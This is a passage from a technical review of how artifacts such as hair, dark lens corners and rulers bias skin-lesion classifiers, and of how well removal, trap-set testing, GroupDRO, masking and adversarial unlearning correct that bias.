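Hair often lies across the lesion, so neither cropping nor cutting out the lesion removes it. According to *Cascaded Hough Transform-Based Hair Mask Generation and Harmonic Inpainting*, the conventional approach has two stages: find the hair pixels, then estimate the skin behind them. Quishpe-Usca, Cuenca-Dominguez and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of hair removal and filtering on melanoma detection*, used a typical version:

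1. The program converts the image to greyscale, so that each pixel has one brightness between 0 and 255.
2. It replaces each pixel with the brightest value in the surrounding square of 17 by 17 pixels. Thin dark lines vanish and large dark areas shrink. It then replaces each pixel with the darkest value in the same square, which restores the large areas but can't bring back the lines. Subtracting the original image from the result leaves only what vanished. This step is called a black-hat transform.
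3. It marks every pixel where the difference exceeds 10 as hair.
4. It fills the marked pixels with a weighted average of their known neighbours, starting at the edge of the gap and working inwards. This is the Telea method of inpainting.

Suppose a hair of brightness 60 crosses skin of brightness 180. After the second step, the line has a brightness of 180. The difference from the original image is 120, so the program marks the line. On plain skin the difference is close to zero.

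The transform detects any small dark structure, whether or not it is hair. A dark dot or thin line of pigment inside the lesion also vanishes in the second step, though doctors look for such structures in a melanoma. On the 300-pixel-wide images in this study, 17 pixels is about 6% of the width, so even fairly large dots are affected. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues list linear pigment structures and straight ruler edges among the things most often confused with hair. The transform misses hair that is lighter than the skin because it detects only dark structures.

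Versions of the algorithm differ in what they erase. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) boosts the contrast before applying the threshold and uses a square of 8 by 8 pixels, which protects larger dots but misses thick hairs. *Segmentation and ABCD rule extraction for skin tumors classification* (2021) finds hairs from how steeply the brightness changes across them, and reports that its method leaves the texture of the tumour unchanged.

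Newer programs learn from examples to remove hair. Ideally, each example would be a pair of photographs of one lesion, before and after shaving, but such pairs are scarce and expensive. Researchers therefore add artificial hair to hairless photographs and train a network to recover the originals. *An Encoder-Decoder CNN for Hair Removal in Dermoscopic Images* (2020) used this method, and *Advancing dermoscopy through a synthetic hair benchmark dataset* (2024) provides a shared set of synthetic examples. A trained network can fill a gap with more convincing skin than an average of neighbouring pixels, but it cannot recover what the hair covered. If a hair hid the only irregular streak in a lesion, the network will probably fill the gap with ordinary pigment.

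Hair-removal programs now score very well on the measures used to test them. *SegFormer Fine-Tuning with Dropout* (2025) reports a Dice score of 0.962 for its hair masks on 500 images (1 means perfect overlap with the reference masks) and a structural similarity of 0.972 for the repaired pictures (1 means identical). Neither score measures whether a classifier makes better diagnoses.

### Does hair removal improve diagnosis?

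Hair removal helps programs that outline lesions, at least in older work. *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of the Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (2017) got its best outlines by combining hair removal with colour correction. This result may not apply to classifiers, because a hair crossing the border of a lesion can distort the outline without changing the diagnosis. *Integrated convolutional neural network for skin cancer classification* (2023) made the stronger claim that restoring images obscured by hair and noise improves diagnosis.

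The comparison by Quishpe-Usca and colleagues gives much less support for that claim. They trained AlexNet, a small, older type of network, on about 9,600 images from ISIC collections and tested it on 1,000 more, half of them malignant. One version used the original images, and the other four used images put through one of four noise filters and then hair removal.

| Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
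|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.19% |
| Fourier filter, hair removed | 90.9% | 88.2% | 93.23% |
| Wavelet filter, hair removed | 91.3% | 87.0% | 95.19% |
| Average blur, hair removed | 90.8% | 87.4% | 93.78% |
| Low-pass filter, hair removed | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.16% |

Three of the four hair-removal treatments lowered accuracy, and the best, the wavelet version, raised it by 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000. The percentages imply that the wavelet version raised 22 false alarms instead of 27 but found 435 of the 500 malignant lesions instead of 438. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so hair removal seems to have made no measurable difference.

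Quishpe-Usca and colleagues conclude that filtering and hair removal improved the model. Their statistical test (p = 0.0042) compares their networks with other published models, so it doesn't address hair removal. They also didn't train a network with hair removal alone or filtering alone, so damage from a filter could have offset a benefit from hair removal without this being visible in their table.

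Hair removal may do little to prevent shortcuts, because hair is a weak cue to the diagnosis. Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, labelled the artifacts in 9,810 images, half of them melanomas. In the training set, hair appears in 57% of the melanomas and 66% of the other lesions, so a rule that called every hairy lesion benign would reach an AUC of only about 0.55. Removing hair therefore can't lower a network's performance much, and any substantial gain would have to come from a clearer view of the lesion. But hair-removal programs can blur the image, which *Machine learning based skin lesion segmentation method* (2022) named as a limitation of the available methods. Blur was also the defect that did the most harm in the tests by Petrie and colleagues.

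### Erasing dark corners

Dark corners are a much stronger cue in the same dataset. They appear in 1,657 of the 3,924 training melanomas and 451 of the 3,924 other training images. Melanomas make up 79% of the training images with dark corners and 39% of those without. Predicting melanoma from dark corners alone would give an AUC of about 0.65 on the validation images.

Pewton and Yap wrote a program to remove the black corners. It finds the circular edge of the lens, crops away as much of the black area as it can while keeping the picture square, and enlarges the crop with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible fine detail. It then inpaints the remaining corners with either the Telea method or a method based on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, which continues lines of equal brightness into the gap. They trained 18 types of network on the original and the cleaned images and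 published these results for the best three.

| Network | Original images, AUC | Telea, AUC | Navier–Stokes, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionResNetV2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

If the networks had relied on dark corners and the cleaning had worked, the AUC should have fallen, because dark corners are linked to melanoma in the validation images too. The best network's AUC fell by 0.01, and the other two networks' AUCs rose. Cropping may have helped by enlarging the lesion, as it probably did in Heidelberg. The networks also started from random weights, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The cleaned images may also still have shown which pictures had contained dark corners.

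Pewton and Yap noticed that the Telea method left a black line around the edge of the former corner and that the Navier–Stokes method left a visible step in colour. In the one image for which they show heatmaps, the highlighted area moved from the corner to the lesion after cleaning, but one image is weak evidence that the networks had stopped using the corners.

Removing an artifact from the training images also doesn't stop it from affecting a network's predictions. Pewton and colleagues trained a network only on images without dark corners and then tested it on 4,124 images with them, half of them melanomas. When the corners covered at least half the picture, the network classified 99% of the melanomas and 99% of the other lesions as melanoma. The researchers point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so the network may have treated the black area as part of a lesion.

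Inpainting the large corners before testing raised the specificity from 0.01 to 0.50 with the Telea method, but lowered the sensitivity from 0.99 to 0.72. The AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.68. On images with small corners, inpainting hardly changed the AUC (0.63 before and 0.62 after). Over the whole test set the AUC reached at most 0.65, far below the 0.88 that the same network had achieved on validation images without corners. Most of that gap must come from something other than the visible corners, perhaps from differences between the sources of the two groups of images. A clinic that uses a network trained on cleaned images also has to clean every new image, and when the cleaning fails, that network can do worse than one trained on some images with corners.

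### Traces of the repair

A leftover line or colour step matters most when the artifact is more common in one class. If every repaired image in Pewton and Yap's dataset kept a detectable seam, the seam would predict melanoma as well as the dark corner did, with an AUC of about 0.65. If the seam were detectable in only half the repaired images, the AUC would still be about 0.57. The network would then rely on the seam instead of the dark corner, and the seam is harder for people to see.

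The super-resolution step could also leave a trace. The program crops and enlarges only images with medium or large corners, and it skips some of those, for instance when the lens edge runs off several sides of the picture. The training set has 736 melanomas and 157 non-melanomas with such corners, so any texture the enlarging network adds would mark a group that is about 82% melanomas, even if the inpainting were perfect.

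Retraining on images with coloured patches erased would be an extreme case, because in the data of Nauta and colleagues patches occur only beside benign lesions. The network could learn that a smooth ellipse of artificial skin means benign. Nauta and colleagues avoided this risk because they erased patches to test a network that they had already trained.

Image-quality scores are a poor check on whether removing an artifact leaves traces that a classifier can use. Pewton and Yap pasted dark corners onto clean photographs and then removed them. For large corners, removal raised structural similarity to the originals from 0.353 to about 0.96. But a one-pixel-wide seam around a circle 200 pixels across covers only 1.3% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so it hardly affects an average over the whole image, though a network can still detect it.

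A direct test is to train an artifact detector on the cleaned images, using labels from before the cleaning. If the detector can't do better than an AUC of 0.5, the cleaning has probably removed both the artifact and its traces. A higher AUC is harder to interpret because artifacts correlate with other factors, such as the clinic, the lens and the size of the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues came closest to this test with their detectors for images with 90% of the pixels covered. But they covered the artifacts with a black box instead of inpainting them, and the uncovered rim could still show part of an artifact.

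A stricter version would start from images that never had the artifact, erase areas in half of them using masks copied from other images, and train a detector to tell the two halves apart. Because the halves would differ only in the repair, a successful detector would have to be using traces of it. Erasing plain skin in enough benign images to make repairs equally common in both classes would partly fix the problem. The network could still detect the repairs, but they would not help it tell the classes apart. None of the hair, background or dark-corner studies described here ran a detector on repaired images.

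Gómez-Martínez and colleagues have produced the labels for such a test, marking whether each of seven artifacts was present in 20,211 images, including 19,000 from ISIC 2019. Two automatic methods labelled every image, and a dermatologist and a computer-vision researcher settled their disagreements. When they checked a sample of ISIC labels on which the methods had agreed, they corrected 2.8%. The dataset doesn't show where the artifacts are in each image, but masks by Wegley and colleagues do for dark corners, rulers and ink.

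Their counts also show why traces of erasure could matter even when an artifact has no link with the diagnosis inside any one clinic. Dark corners appear in 92% of PH2 images, 33% of ISIC 2019 images and 1.7% of images from Derm7pt, a set drawn from the Atlas. A program that erased them from all three would alter nearly every PH2 image and almost no Derm7pt image. In a pooled training set, the seams it left would reveal which collection an image came from, as rulers and dark corners revealed the clinic in the two-clinic example.

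## Tests that reverse the link between artifact and diagnosis

Most of the networks trained on cleaned images in the last section were tested on images from the same collection as their training images. Researchers usually shuffle a collection, train on most of it and test on the rest, so a shortcut works on both parts and a network that ignores it loses an advantage. As Bissoto and colleagues noted in 2020, an unbiased network can therefore do worse than a biased one on the same test images. But a drop in performance doesn't show that a method worked, since a network that guesses also has a low AUC.

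A trap set consists of test images on which relying on an artifact leads to the wrong diagnosis. Researchers have used trap sets to test several methods for correcting this reliance.

### Building a trap set

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) explain in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* how an optimisation program splits the images into training and test sets so that the association between artifacts and diagnosis differs as much as possible between the two. For example, it might put most melanomas with dark corners into the training set and most benign lesions with dark corners into the test set. A network that learns to associate dark corners with melanoma then gives those benign lesions high melanoma scores.

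The 2020 trap sets divide the 2,594 hand-annotated ISIC 2018 images into training and test images. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) counted the artifacts in one of these trap sets, which has 1,822 training images and 772 test images.

| Artifact | Benign, training | Malignant, training | Benign, test | Malignant, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 27% | 61% | 55% | 7% |
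| Hair | 72% | 41% | 34% | 75% |
| Gel border | 13% | 24% | 64% | 0% |
| Gel bubbles | 58% | 35% | 27% | 84% |
| Ruler | 31% | 81% | 86% | 8% |
| Ink | 4% | 17% | 52% | 0% |
| Patches | 8% | 1% | 12% | 0% |

About a fifth of the lesions in each part are malignant. In the training images, a lesion with a ruler therefore has a 40% chance of being malignant, compared with 6% for one without. In the test images, the chances are about 2% with a ruler and 61% without. A program that called every lesion with a ruler malignant and all others benign would have an AUC of 0.75 on the training images and 0.11 on the test images. An AUC below 0.5 on a trap set suggests that a network is using the shortcut, whereas on an ordinary test set it would suggest a programming error.

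*Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) made the strength of the trap adjustable and used the larger ISIC 2019 set. It excluded basal and squamous cell carcinomas, leaving melanoma and benign lesions, with 12,360 images for training, 2,060 for validation and 6,182 for testing. A bias factor between 0 and 1 sets the probability that an image goes to the part chosen by the optimisation program rather than to a random part. A factor of 0 gives an ordinary random split and a factor of 1 gives the full trap. The table shows how strongly each artifact correlates with melanoma at two settings.

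| Artifact | Factor 0.5, training | Factor 0.5, test | Factor 1, training | Factor 1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | +0.233 | −0.129 | +0.360 | −0.438 |
| Hair | −0.185 | +0.083 | −0.282 | +0.296 |
| Gel border | +0.083 | −0.156 | +0.178 | −0.350 |
| Gel bubbles | +0.052 | +0.038 | +0.056 | +0.049 |
| Ruler | +0.246 | −0.074 | +0.352 | −0.335 |
| Ink | +0.048 | −0.025 | +0.096 | −0.113 |
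| Patches | −0.110 | −0.217 | −0.062 | −0.319 |

At a factor of 0, the ruler's correlation with the diagnosis is +0.142 in the training images and +0.162 in the test images. The full trap more than doubles the training correlation and reverses the test correlation.

The link with the diagnosis reverses for only five of the seven artifacts. Gel bubbles have almost no link with the diagnosis in either the training or the test images. Patches go with benign lesions in both, and more strongly in the test images, so a network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion scores better. Nauta and colleagues found patches only beside benign lesions in their ISIC images, so the program may have had too few melanomas with patches to reverse this link.

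At a factor of 1, standard training of a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, gave an average AUC of 0.58 over ten runs. The 2020 networks had done very well on their training and validation images before failing the trap test. Validation didn't reveal the problem because the validation images have the same links between artifacts and diagnosis as the training images. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that in the 2020 sets, the validation images are a subset of the training images.

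### Training for the worst group

A method called GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) tries to stop a network from learning the shortcut at all. It changes what the network minimises during training. The loss of an image is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct diagnosis. Standard training minimises the average loss over all n images:

(1/n) × sum of loss(image) over all images

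GroupDRO divides the images into groups beforehand and minimises the largest of the group averages:

maximum over groups g of [average loss over the images in g]

Suppose a ruler suggests the right diagnosis in 900 training images and the wrong one in 100. A network that uses the ruler might have an average loss of 0.2 on the 900 and 1.5 on the 100, while a network that uses only the lesion might have 0.4 on both. Standard training minimizes the overall average loss, so it favors the network that uses the ruler (0.33 versus 0.40). GroupDRO minimizes the worst-group loss, so it favors the network that uses only the lesion (0.4 versus 1.5). In practice, it does this by giving each group a weight and raising the weight of groups with a high loss.

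If the 900 and the 100 were in one group, GroupDRO would use only their average of 0.33. Bissoto and colleagues therefore gave each combination of artifacts and diagnosis its own group, for instance "benign with a ruler and dark corners" or "melanoma with hair only". Seven artifacts that can each be present or absent, combined with two diagnoses, make 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible groups, of which over 90 contained at least one training image. The 12,360 images average fewer than 140 per non-empty group, and some of these groups have only a few.

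Each hospital could also be treated as a group, as studies in other fields have done, but hospitals differ in many ways at once, such as cameras, patients and the proportion of melanomas. The researchers argue that groups should differ in only one or a few ways. *EPVT* (2023) tested a different kind of network on six trap sets with factors from 0 to 1. It divided ISIC 2019 images into only five groups: dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers and clean images. The smallest group still has 672 images, but each group appears to contain both diagnoses, so training for the worst-performing group would not single out benign lesions with rulers.

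A large network can memorise its training images and still fail on new images from small groups. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed that when a network's average training loss is near zero, its worst-group training loss is too, which leaves GroupDRO almost no loss to reduce. They had to stop training early or penalise large weights heavily, which raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks. Bissoto and colleagues adopted both measures, along with a setting that makes the network fit small groups more closely.

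At a factor of 1, GroupDRO reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for standard training. Representation self-challenging repeatedly switches off the features that the network relies on most, to make it learn others. This method needs no artifact labels, but it reached only 0.59. An earlier attempt at adversarial unlearning reached 0.54 on a different dataset.

GroupDRO's results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. Bissoto and colleagues usually chose these settings on validation images split at random from the training images. Those images have the same shortcuts, so they tend to favour settings that let the network keep using them. When the researchers instead chose the settings by looking at results on the trap test, GroupDRO reached 0.77. That is not a fair estimate of its performance, because a clinic has no trap test, but the change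 in settings alone raised the score by 0.09, almost as much as GroupDRO's whole gain over standard training. GroupDRO, Sagawa and Hashimoto's method, is meant for a validation set in which all artifacts are equally common, but Bissoto and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since nobody knows in advance what an unbiased set would look like.

In low-bias splits, GroupDRO did worse than standard training. Bissoto and colleagues think this is because the network no longer used artifacts that would have helped on those test images. This is plausible, but stronger penalties and a heavy emphasis on groups with few images could also make a network worse at judging lesions. The AUC would fall in either case, so we can't tell from the low-bias results whether the drop is harmless.

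Another research group had less success with GroupDRO. *Discover and Cure* (2023) found that it did about as well as standard training on ISIC images, or worse. JTT, a different reweighting method, had an AUC 3% below standard training. The paper attributes JTT's result to the scarcity of images that contradict the shortcut, since reweighting can only emphasise images already in the training set. Its ISIC images are probably the 2020 trap sets, which have about a seventh as many training images as the 2022 ones. The 0.10 gain therefore may not hold beyond the one large dataset, with very detailed groups, on which it was measured.

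### Masking the background at test time

Bissoto and colleagues also tried leaving the network alone and changing the test images. Their procedure, NoiseCrop, has four steps:

1. Take an outline of the lesion. Where ISIC has none, a second network draws one.
2. Replace the outline with its convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would make around it. The outline then only has to cover the lesion roughly.
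3. Replace every pixel outside the hull with random noise, drawn evenly from 0 to 255 in each colour channel.
4. Crop to the hull and enlarge the result until the lesion is as large as possible, without changing its proportions.

The last step removes differences in apparent size, which Bissoto and colleagues considered an unreliable cue.

NoiseCrop raised the AUC of standard training from 0.58 to above 0.72 at a factor of 1. The network weights were the same, so the improvement came only from changing the images. Applying NoiseCrop after GroupDRO gave an AUC of 0.74, the best result with settings chosen fairly.

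Like cropping photographs for an already trained network, NoiseCrop hides artifacts without changing the network, so the result reflects what the network had already learned. A network that had learned only rulers and dark corners would have been close to guessing once these were masked. To reach 0.72, it must also have learned to recognise features of the lesion, which the artifacts had been outweighing on unmasked images. Hair and ruler marks on top of the lesion survive the masking, but they can't explain the gain because their links with the diagnosis are reversed in the test images.

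Adding NoiseCrop to GroupDRO raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.74, so the networks trained with GroupDRO were probably still using something in the background or the lesion's size. If GroupDRO had completely removed the reliance on the background, masking should have helped little, or done some harm by taking away useful skin. Heatmaps also suggest that GroupDRO only partly removed the reliance on artifacts. On melanomas from the trap test, the researchers often found that the network with standard training focused on a ruler and the GroupDRO network on the lesion, but in a few cases the reverse was true. They describe these examples as cherry-picked.

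NoiseCrop also lowered the AUC in low-bias splits. The researchers think the unmasked networks may have scored higher only because they used shortcuts that happened to work. But some of the loss could be real, because the mask also hides useful skin around the lesion and the training images contain nothing like the noise.

### Masking the training images too

The 2020 study had already trained and tested networks on trap sets in which the average background described earlier replaced everything outside the lesion. The table gives the AUC on the trap test over five splits.

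| Network | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.447 | 0.624 |
| Inceptionv4 | 0.526 | 0.558 |

The ResNet18 trained on original images did worse than guessing, so it must have used cues that were reversed in the test images. Replacing the background raised its AUC by 0.177. Inceptionv4, a deeper network, gained only 0.032, which is little more than the variation between runs (0.018 and 0.024). Neither network came close to performing well, even though rulers, patches and dark corners beside the lesion were no longer visible.

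This replacement keeps the lesion's size and position, as well as any artifacts on top of the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues think researchers have to deal with bias in a network's features instead of in the pixels.

NoiseCrop reached 0.72 with standard training, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that masking works better at test time than during training. The 2022 networks were of a different type, had nearly seven times as many training images, and used a differently built trap set. NoiseCrop also removes size, which the average background doesn't. The order could still matter. A network trained on masked images can't learn the background shortcuts, but it can learn those that remain on the lesion, and the trap set's exaggerated links would make this more likely. A network trained on whole images has easier shortcuts to learn, and the later masking removes most of those.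 Training the same type of network on NoiseCrop images and on whole images from the same trap set would show whether the order matters.

### Choosing features with a few clicks

NoiseCrop needs an outline of every lesion. Dermatologists take time to draw these outlines and often disagree about them. *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) replaces the outline with a few points that a person marks on the image, with positive points on the lesion and negative points on the background or, in a second version, on artifacts.

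The method works on the network's internal features instead of its pixels. The last layer before the final classification consists of many channels, each of which is a coarse map of where in the image some pattern occurs. The program enlarges each map to the size of the image and reads off its values at the marked points. If S₊ is the sum of a channel's values at the positive points and S₋ the sum at the negative points, the channel's score is

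α × S₊ − (1 − α) × S₋

For each image, the program keeps the 10% of channels with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The network makes its diagnosis from the remaining channels, which can differ between images.

A lower α gives the negative points more weight. Suppose one channel has a value of 3.0 on the lesion and 1.5 on a ruler, and another has 1.0 and 0.2. With α = 0.4 the scores are 0.30 and 0.28, so the program ranks the first channel slightly higher even though it also responds to the ruler. With α = 0.2 the scores are −0.60 and 0.04, so the program ranks the second channel higher because it responds only weakly to the ruler. The researchers used 0.4 for general background points and tried 0.2 when they knew the points lay on artifacts.

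They marked four kinds of artifact by hand in the test images: dark corners, rulers, ink and patches. They left out hair, gel bubbles and gel borders, which are hard to describe with a few points. The table shows the AUC at a bias factor of 1, averaged over five runs. Half the points are always positive and half negative, and the points on the lesion and background are chosen at random using the lesion outlines.

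| Points placed on | Number of points | α | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 0 | – | 0.584 |
| Lesion and background | 2 | 0.4 | 0.682 |
| Lesion and background | 10 | 0.4 | 0.716 |
| Lesion and background | 40 | 0.4 | 0.733 |
| Lesion and background | 100 | 0.4 | 0.739 |
| Lesion and artifacts | 2 | 0.4 | 0.696 |
| Lesion and artifacts | 2 | 0.2 | 0.722 |
| Lesion and artifacts | 40 | 0.4 | 0.733 |
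| Lesion and artifacts | 40 | 0.2 | 0.750 |

A single pair of points gives most of the gain. NoiseCrop reached 0.727 in the same experiment, with a spread of 0.031 between runs, so even the best version of Test-Time Selection is not clearly ahead of it at this factor. Test-Time Selection does take much less work, because it needs two clicks instead of an outline. Bissoto and colleagues report that it beat NoiseCrop at every bias factor, and they suspect that the noise background disturbs the network. Points on artifacts also leave the surrounding skin available, which matters for conditions such as actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, where that skin helps with the diagnosis.

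The researchers marked artifacts only in the test images, so they had no separate marked images for choosing α = 0.2. The 0.750 may therefore be slightly too high, and 0.733 is the safer figure for 40 points.

Two existing methods that adjust a network during testing scored 0.567 and 0.541, no better than the unadjusted network. Both rely on statistics from a large batch of test images, but the experiment supplied one image at a time, as a doctor would.

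Test-Time Selection also leaves the network's reliance on the cue in place. The weights don't change, and without the marked points the network's score falls back to 0.584. The ruler is still in the input, and the method drops only the channels that respond to it. A channel that responds on the lesion whenever a ruler is nearby could survive the selection, because a deep network's activation at one location depends on much of the image. The person placing the points must also recognise the artifact, or at least know where the lesion ends.

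Zaigrajew and colleagues compared methods that correct a network's features without marking each image. Each method finds a direction in the features that corresponds to an artifact, then subtracts each image's component along that direction. They tested four artifacts (dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers) on a 2020 trap set, using general-purpose image networks with a small classifier on top. They were mainly interested in how much the correction changes accuracy on images without the artifact, which ideally is not at all. With one of the networks, a direction from a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, changed accuracy by 1.6 points on average, within the uncertainty of zero. The simplest method, which takes the difference between the average features with and without the artifact, changed it by 9.0 points. The trap set probably explains part of this difference.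 In its training images, a lesion with a ruler is six times as likely to be malignant as one without, so the difference between the averages reflects some of the diagnosis as well as the ruler.

### How weak a link can be

At a factor of 1, the links in the trap sets are stronger than those in the original ISIC data, so the results may not apply to ordinary training. The 2023 study of small shifts addresses this by adding an artificial shortcut whose strength the researchers could control. They placed a coloured square covering about 8% of the picture at the border of every training image from HAM10000. At a training bias of 70%, for instance, 70% of the images in one class have a square of one colour and 30% have a square of a second colour, and these proportions are reversed in the other class. They trained networks at eight bias levels from 52% to 80%.

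At a bias of 52%, the square is almost useless as a cue, since a program that looked only at its colour would reach an AUC of 0.52. For classes of equal size, the correlation between colour and diagnosis is twice the bias minus one, so it is 0.04 at 52%, 0.12 at 56% and 0.60 at 80%. The seven real artifacts in the ISIC 2018 images have correlations of up to 0.13, which corresponds to a bias of about 56%. The ruler's correlation of 0.352 at the full trap setting corresponds to about 68%.

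The researchers tested each network on four kinds of image: with squares linked to the diagnosis as in training, with the same colours but a different link, with no squares, and with squares in new colours. As the training bias rose, performance improved when the link was the same and worsened when it was different. The change followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale and began at the weakest levels of bias, so there was no safe threshold below which the networks did not use the squares. But the straight line also means that a weak link has a small effect. If 50% means no link, a bias of 56% has only about a fifth of the effect of a bias of 80%.

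When the test images had no squares, or squares in new colours, performance hardly depended on the training bias, so the networks had learned to recognise the lesion about as well from heavily biased training sets as from mildly biased ones. This supports the interpretation of NoiseCrop and Test-Time Selection above. It is also cleaner evidence, because these test images never had the shortcut and so needed no mask or noise that could disturb the network. The results held when GroupDRO replaced standard training, which is discouraging because GroupDRO is meant to prevent such shortcuts.

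They ran the same experiment on nine tasks with everyday photographs, such as telling insects from buildings, and measured the slope of performance against training bias. The slopes were 1.17 with the same link and 1.22 with a different one, compared with 0.13 without squares and 0.14 with squares in new colours. On kinds of objects absent from training, the first two slopes fell to 0.98 and 1.10. The researchers had instead expected the network to rely more on a familiar square when the objects were unfamiliar. The difference is modest, and they offer no firm explanation.

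### Limits of trap sets

Trap sets are a much stricter test than an ordinary split, and the drop to 0.58 is strong evidence that standard training uses something correlated with the artifacts, but weaker evidence about what that something is. In the two-clinic example, rulers and dark corners both indicated which clinic an image came from. A program that reverses the link between rulers and melanoma would have to move images from the two clinics into different parts of the split, which would also disturb the link between melanoma and anything else that differs between the clinics, such as colour rendering. A network that had never used a ruler could therefore fail this test because it relied on the camera's colours. The success of masking suggests that much of the problem lies in the background or the size of the lesion, since the camera's colours would still be visible on the lesion.

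A network can also do well on a trap set by relying on an artifact that nobody annotated. Trap sets reverse only the links that the annotations cover, so an unannotated artifact that doesn't tend to appear with an annotated one is as useful in the test images as in training. In their slides for a 2022 workshop, Bissoto and colleagues say their methods have the same limit and improve robustness only to known biases. Their networks also had mixed results on images from other collections.

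The artifact labels in the ISIC 2019 trap sets are uncertain because nobody had labelled the images by hand. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network for each artifact on the ISIC 2018 labels and used these networks to label the ISIC 2019 images. Similar detectors had done much worse on the Atlas than on ISIC 2018 images. ISIC 2019 includes images from Barcelona that the 2018 set doesn't have, so the error rate could be higher there. Wrong labels put images in the wrong GroupDRO groups, which could make GroupDRO look worse than it is. They also make the reversal weaker than the correlations suggest, which could make the trap easier.

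Better labels now exist. Three reviewers checked the ink masks by Wegley and colleagues, and two checked the dark corners. A program found the rulers and hairs, with manual corrections where needed. With these labels and those by Gómez-Martínez and colleagues, researchers could rebuild the trap sets and count the images that the 2022 networks labelled wrongly.

Another weakness of the 2020 sets is their small number of melanomas. The test part of the one that Zaigrajew and colleagues examined has about 155, of which only 13 have a ruler, 10 have dark corners and none have ink. The researchers themselves report that earlier work found ink particularly harmful for recognising melanomas in the ISIC 2019 competition, but that effect can't be measured on a test set with no inked melanomas. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that the five trap sets share many images and have very similar biases,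 so they used only one. The five splits are therefore not independent, and the spread across them in the 2020 results is probably too small.

Comparisons between bias factors have a similar problem. Each factor produces a different split, so the test images change along with the strength of the link, and some of the difference between factors of 0.5 and 1 may come from the lesions in each test set. The coloured squares avoid this because the lesions stay the same. Rane and colleagues also kept the lesions the same in their 2026 experiments. They excluded 795 ISIC images with a real lens outline and pasted an artificial one into different shares of the melanoma images. Networks trained without pasted outlines gave them a baseline in which the outline was known to have no link to melanoma. However, a pasted artifact may be easier or harder for a network to learn than a real one.

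The full trap is harsher than anything a clinic is likely to meet. A hospital might have fewer rulers than the training images or a different kind, but it is unlikely to put them beside nearly all its moles and almost none of its melanomas. GroupDRO and NoiseCrop both lowered the AUC at the milder settings, which are closer to practice. A clinic choosing between these methods would want to know how often its own images contradict the training data, and whether the AUC lost at low bias came from shortcuts or from diagnostic information, but trap sets can't be used to find out either.

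## Adversarial unlearning of artifact labels

Adversarial unlearning changes a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before it makes a diagnosis, whereas GroupDRO changes how much each training image counts and masking changes the image itself. During training, a second classifier learns to detect the artifact from these features, while the network's features are adjusted to make that classifier fail. If this succeeds, the network has stopped using the artifact, and a clinic needs no masks, crops or clicks. However, somebody first has to label the artifact in the training images.

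### One feature extractor and two heads

The network has three parts. The feature extractor turns an image into features, the diagnosis head uses them to estimate the probability of malignancy, and the artifact head uses them to estimate whether the image contains an artifact such as a ruler. Ordinary training calculates how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In adversarial unlearning, the artifact head's weights move so that it detects rulers better, but the extractor's weights move so that the artifact head detects them worse. The extractor and the diagnosis head also learn the diagnosis as usual.

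One way to do this is gradient reversal. The program multiplies the artifact head's gradient by a negative number before passing it back to the extractor, which therefore minimises

diagnosis loss − μ × artifact loss

where μ sets the strength. Reversal has a weakness. It rewards the extractor for every drop in the probability that the artifact head gives to the right answer, even below 50%. A head that calls every image with a ruler ruler-free has a very high loss, but swapping its answers would recover every ruler.

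Learning Not to Learn adds a term that favours uncertainty. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, started from the mutual information between the artifact and the features, which measures how much the features reveal about the artifact. It equals the uncertainty about the artifact before seeing the features minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The training data fix the uncertainty beforehand, so the extractor can only lower the mutual information by raising what remains. Nobody can calculate that quantity directly, so the artifact head's probabilities stand in for it. If q(b) is the probability that the head gives to artifact label b, the extractor minimises

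diagnosis loss + λ × [sum over b of q(b) × log q(b)] − μ × artifact loss

The bracketed sum is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and is lowest when the head gives all labels the same probability.

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, used a confusion loss instead of gradient reversal. With n possible artifact labels, it is

−(1/n) × [sum over b of log q(b)]

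This is also lowest when all labels are equally probable. Improving the artifact head and confusing it are opposite goals, so the program alternates between them. It first trains the artifact head alone, then holds that head fixed and trains the rest of the network on the diagnosis loss plus α times the confusion loss. The table shows both terms for an artifact head with two labels, using natural logarithms.

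| Artifact head's output | Confusion loss | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.92 | −0.50 |
| 95% / 5% | 1.52 | −0.20 |
| 99% / 1% | 2.31 | −0.06 |

For a 95/5 prediction, for example, the confusion loss is −½ × (log 0.95 + log 0.05) = 1.52. As the head's confidence rises from 95% to 99%, the confusion loss increases by 0.78 but the entropy term by only 0.14. The confusion loss therefore gives a much stronger gradient than the entropy term when the artifact head is already confident, as it usually is with an obvious cue like a ruler.

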